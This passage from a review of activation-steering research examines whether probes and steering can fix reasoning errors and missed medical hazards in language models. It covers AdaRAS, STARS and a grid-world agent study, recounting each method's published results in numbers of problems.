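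Timing may be another obstacle. At the end of the prompt, a probe correctly predicted whether an error would be an overthinking error only 54.4% of the time, so the useful signal appears while the model is answering. Liu also cites research by Zur and colleagues in which steering failed once a model had committed to a line of reasoning, even though its activations still reflected uncertainty. If both findings hold elsewhere, there may be little time between the first reliable warning and when steering stops working.

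### Missed emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a more dangerous error, the failure to recognise medical hazards. They gave two models 400 patient messages and vignettes, 144 of which described a hazard such as anaphylaxis or a drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of the hazards, although a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

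That contrast probably overstates how much information the model failed to use. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients, so a classifier that recognised only who wrote the text would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

The researchers then switched off the 20 concepts most associated with each hazard in Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through thousands of named medical concepts. In Qwen, they amplified features that a second network had extracted from the activations, or added a vector to them that pointed from missed hazards towards recognised ones. The table counts only the hazardous cases.

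| Intervention | Missed hazards repaired | Recognised hazards spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling, random concepts off | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, extracted features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, added vector, weak | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, added vector, ten times stronger | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

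Changing the relevant concepts in Steerling was no better than changing random ones. The strong vector in Qwen gave the best result, a net gain of 15 recognised hazards. But a vector that makes the model recognise more hazards can also cause false alarms. Qwen had correctly passed about 216 harmless cases, and 15 new false alarms among them would cancel the gain in overall accuracy. That trade-off could still be worthwhile in triage, because missing an emergency is usually worse than sending someone to a doctor unnecessarily.

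### Steering only when failure is likely

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, report much better results with a method called AdaRAS. It changes a few selected neurons, which are single numbers inside a layer's feed-forward part, and does so only when a detector predicts failure. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B:

1. The researchers collected right and wrong chains of thought for the same problems, usually four pairs for each of about 15 problems.
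2. They averaged every neuron's activation over each chain of thought and subtracted the average for wrong chains from the average for right ones.
3. They kept only neurons whose average was positive in one group and negative in the other, then chose the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of the total.
4. Before the model answered a new problem, a separate classifier read its activations on the prompt and predicted whether it would fail.
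5. If the classifier predicted failure, the researchers shifted the 50 neurons towards their values in right chains at every token the model wrote.

Using pairs from the same problem keeps the direction from merely separating easy questions from hard ones. The classifier that decides when to steer may still rely on difficulty, since it sees only the prompt. Its AUROC was 0.83 on AIME, where the method helped most.

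The gains were 13.0 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 13.6 on AIME 2025, but the test sets had only 23 and 22 problems because Dong and colleagues had set aside the others for choosing neurons. The table converts the published percentages for mathematics into numbers of problems solved.

| Test set | Problems | Solved before | Solved with AdaRAS | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 11 | 14 | +13.0 |
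| AIME 2025 | 22 | 9 | 12 | +13.6 |
| AMC-12 | 91 | 60 | 64 | +4.4 |
| AIME-Extend | 150 | 71 | 79 | +5.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 424 | 432 | +1.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,165 | 1,175 | +0.8 |

The two largest gains are each a net three problems, and changing the prompt had effects of similar size. Removing the phrase "Let's think step by step" changed the unsteered model's score from 11 to 7 on the 2024 problems and from 9 to 11 on the 2025 problems. With AdaRAS and the shorter prompt, the model solved 10 and 11, so AdaRAS still helped on the 2024 problems but not on the 2025 problems.

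The way the model chose its tokens also mattered. In the main tests, it always took the most probable next token. Dong and colleagues also ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model four times with the random sampling its developers recommend. AdaRAS raised the total of correct answers from 56 to 57 out of 92 on AIME 2024, and from 66 to 67 out of 88 on AIME 2025. With a 14-billion-parameter model and no sampling, AdaRAS added no correct answers on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025.

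A small benefit for this model is plausible, and the consistency of the results is better evidence for it than the size of the AIME gains. Accuracy rose on all six mathematics sets and on four programming tests. Across the mathematics sets, the model solved 36 more problems out of 2,105, a gain of 1.7 percentage points.

When the researchers removed the classifier and steered every problem, the model solved 13 of the 2024 problems and 10 of the 2025 ones, so gating added one problem on the first set and two on the second. Steering randomly chosen neurons reduced the totals to 8 and 6. These differences are in the direction Dong and colleagues expected, but they are too small to measure how much gating contributes. When the researchers added the same classifier to steering with probe weights, the model solved two more problems on the first set and two fewer on the second.

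### The accounting formula with a gate

Gating changes the accounting formula in a simple way. Let *s* be the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and *p* the share of right answers that it flags. Only flagged answers can change, so

change in accuracy = *e*·*s*·*f* − (1 − *e*)·*p*·*h*

With *e* = 0.10, *f* = 0.30 and *h* = 0.05, steering all of 1,000 answers corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones and makes 45 of the 900 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points. Steering only the answers flagged by the detector from the earlier example (*s* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.2) corrects 24 and makes 9 wrong, so accuracy rises by 1.5 points.

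Rearranging the formula shows how good the detector has to be. Gated steering raises accuracy if

*s*/*p* > (1 − *e*)·*h* / (*e*·*f*)

In this example, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the detector must flag wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate it flags right ones. It flags them at four times the rate.

The calculation again assumes that *f* and *h* are the same among flagged answers as among all answers. If *f* fell from 30% to about 11% among flagged answers, the gain would disappear. To check the assumption, researchers would have to count repaired and spoiled answers separately for flagged and unflagged cases.

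A weak detector would add little to Liu's flexible edit, which repaired 140 answers and spoiled 104, a net gain of 36. Liu's correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.61 on the test questions. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it could flag about 58% of wrong answers and 42% of right ones. Under the same assumption about *f* and *h*, editing only the flagged answers would repair 81 and spoil 44, a net gain of 37. This would prevent 60 losses but block 59 repairs. A detector that flagged 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones (*s* = 0.8, *p* = 0.2) would raise the net gain to about 91.

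Liu tested a gated version of fixed-vector steering on 300 questions and found no significant improvement. A test of that size could easily miss a gain of one or two points.

### Redirecting a model or stopping it

Activations can also show when to intervene, while ordinary text does the redirecting. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, built such a system and called it STARS. At each token *t*, it measures how far the activations in one layer have moved since the previous token:

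size of the change = |*h*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁| / |*h*ₜ₋₁|

Most spikes, or unusually large values, are harmless. When the researchers read the text around 151 of them, 73% marked ordinary steps, such as the start of a calculation, while the rest came with hesitation or repetition. STARS therefore acts only if the activations have also sharply reversed direction. If the new state closely resembles one at an earlier reversal, STARS inserts a passage that begins "Wait. This line of thinking is looping." Otherwise, it inserts a passage prompting the model to check whether its new direction fits the question.

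Lee and colleagues compared this with stopping the model at a spike when it gave its next token a probability above 90%. ConditionedMath contains familiar problems with an added condition that changes the answer. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Model and test | No intervention | Stop at a spike | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, ConditionedMath | 46.5% | 43.9% | 53.1% |
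| DeepSeek 7B, ConditionedMath | 48.1% | 33.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ConditionedMath | 56.5% | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 22.7% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2025 | 39.3% | 28.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 70.7% | 68.0% | 77.3% |

Redirecting did better than stopping in every row, but the stopping rule was poor, because a model can be sure of its next word without having settled on an answer. Another early-exit method, which prompts the model for a trial answer and stops if the model is confident in it, scored 45.8% with DeepSeek 7B on ConditionedMath. That is about nine points below STARS, compared with 21 for the first stopping rule.

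The test sets were again small, with 52 problems in ConditionedMath. The gain for DeepSeek 7B was 17 more right answers in 260 attempts. Adding a fixed warning to the prompt that the problem contained an unusual condition raised Qwen3-4B to 67.7%, well above its score with STARS, but didn't help DeepSeek 7B.

It is also unclear how much reading the activations helps. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two inserted passages, so that DeepSeek 7B received the wrong one for its situation, it still scored 53.8%. Distinguishing a loop from a change of direction therefore added little. To show that the timing matters, researchers would need to insert the same passages at random moments.

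Some commitments produced no usable spike. In one problem, a leaking two-gallon bucket holds (2/3)ⁿ gallons after *n* miles, and the task is to find how much remains after three miles. The formula gives 8/27. DeepSeek 7B concluded that the formula omitted the initial two gallons, doubled the result to 16/27 and finished before STARS could intervene. In another problem, STARS interrupted the model, but the model then reaffirmed its misreading of the question.

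### One sentence against a change of activations

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) compared changes to text and activations in the same model. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers stopped its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. It changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

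They first added a sentence in the model's own voice saying that it had checked the grid again and the correct move was the one it currently ranked second. They analysed 201 cases in which the model eventually made a different move. The sentence always switched the forced choice when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence switched the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

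They then changed the activations at up to 12 tokens just before the forced choice.

| Change to the activations | Choice switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a vector associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the state with that from another case | 0% |
| Replace the whole state with that from another case | 20.8% |

Targeted steering did no better than random steering. Okcu and colleagues chose these tokens because a probe could predict from their activations how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. Those activations may still have been a poor place to change which move it favoured. The researchers also had no vector known to steer this model successfully that they could use to check the method. They limit their conclusion to the layers and edits they tested.

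The researchers measured the choice immediately after adding the sentence. The sentence's effect might fade if the model kept reasoning, as happened with the wrong answers that Zhou and colleagues planted.

Okcu and colleagues measured whether the choice changed, not whether it improved. Across the points they examined, the model already preferred one of the best available moves 76.7% of the time. Anyone using such a sentence to correct errors would need to know when the current choice was wrong and which move to name instead.
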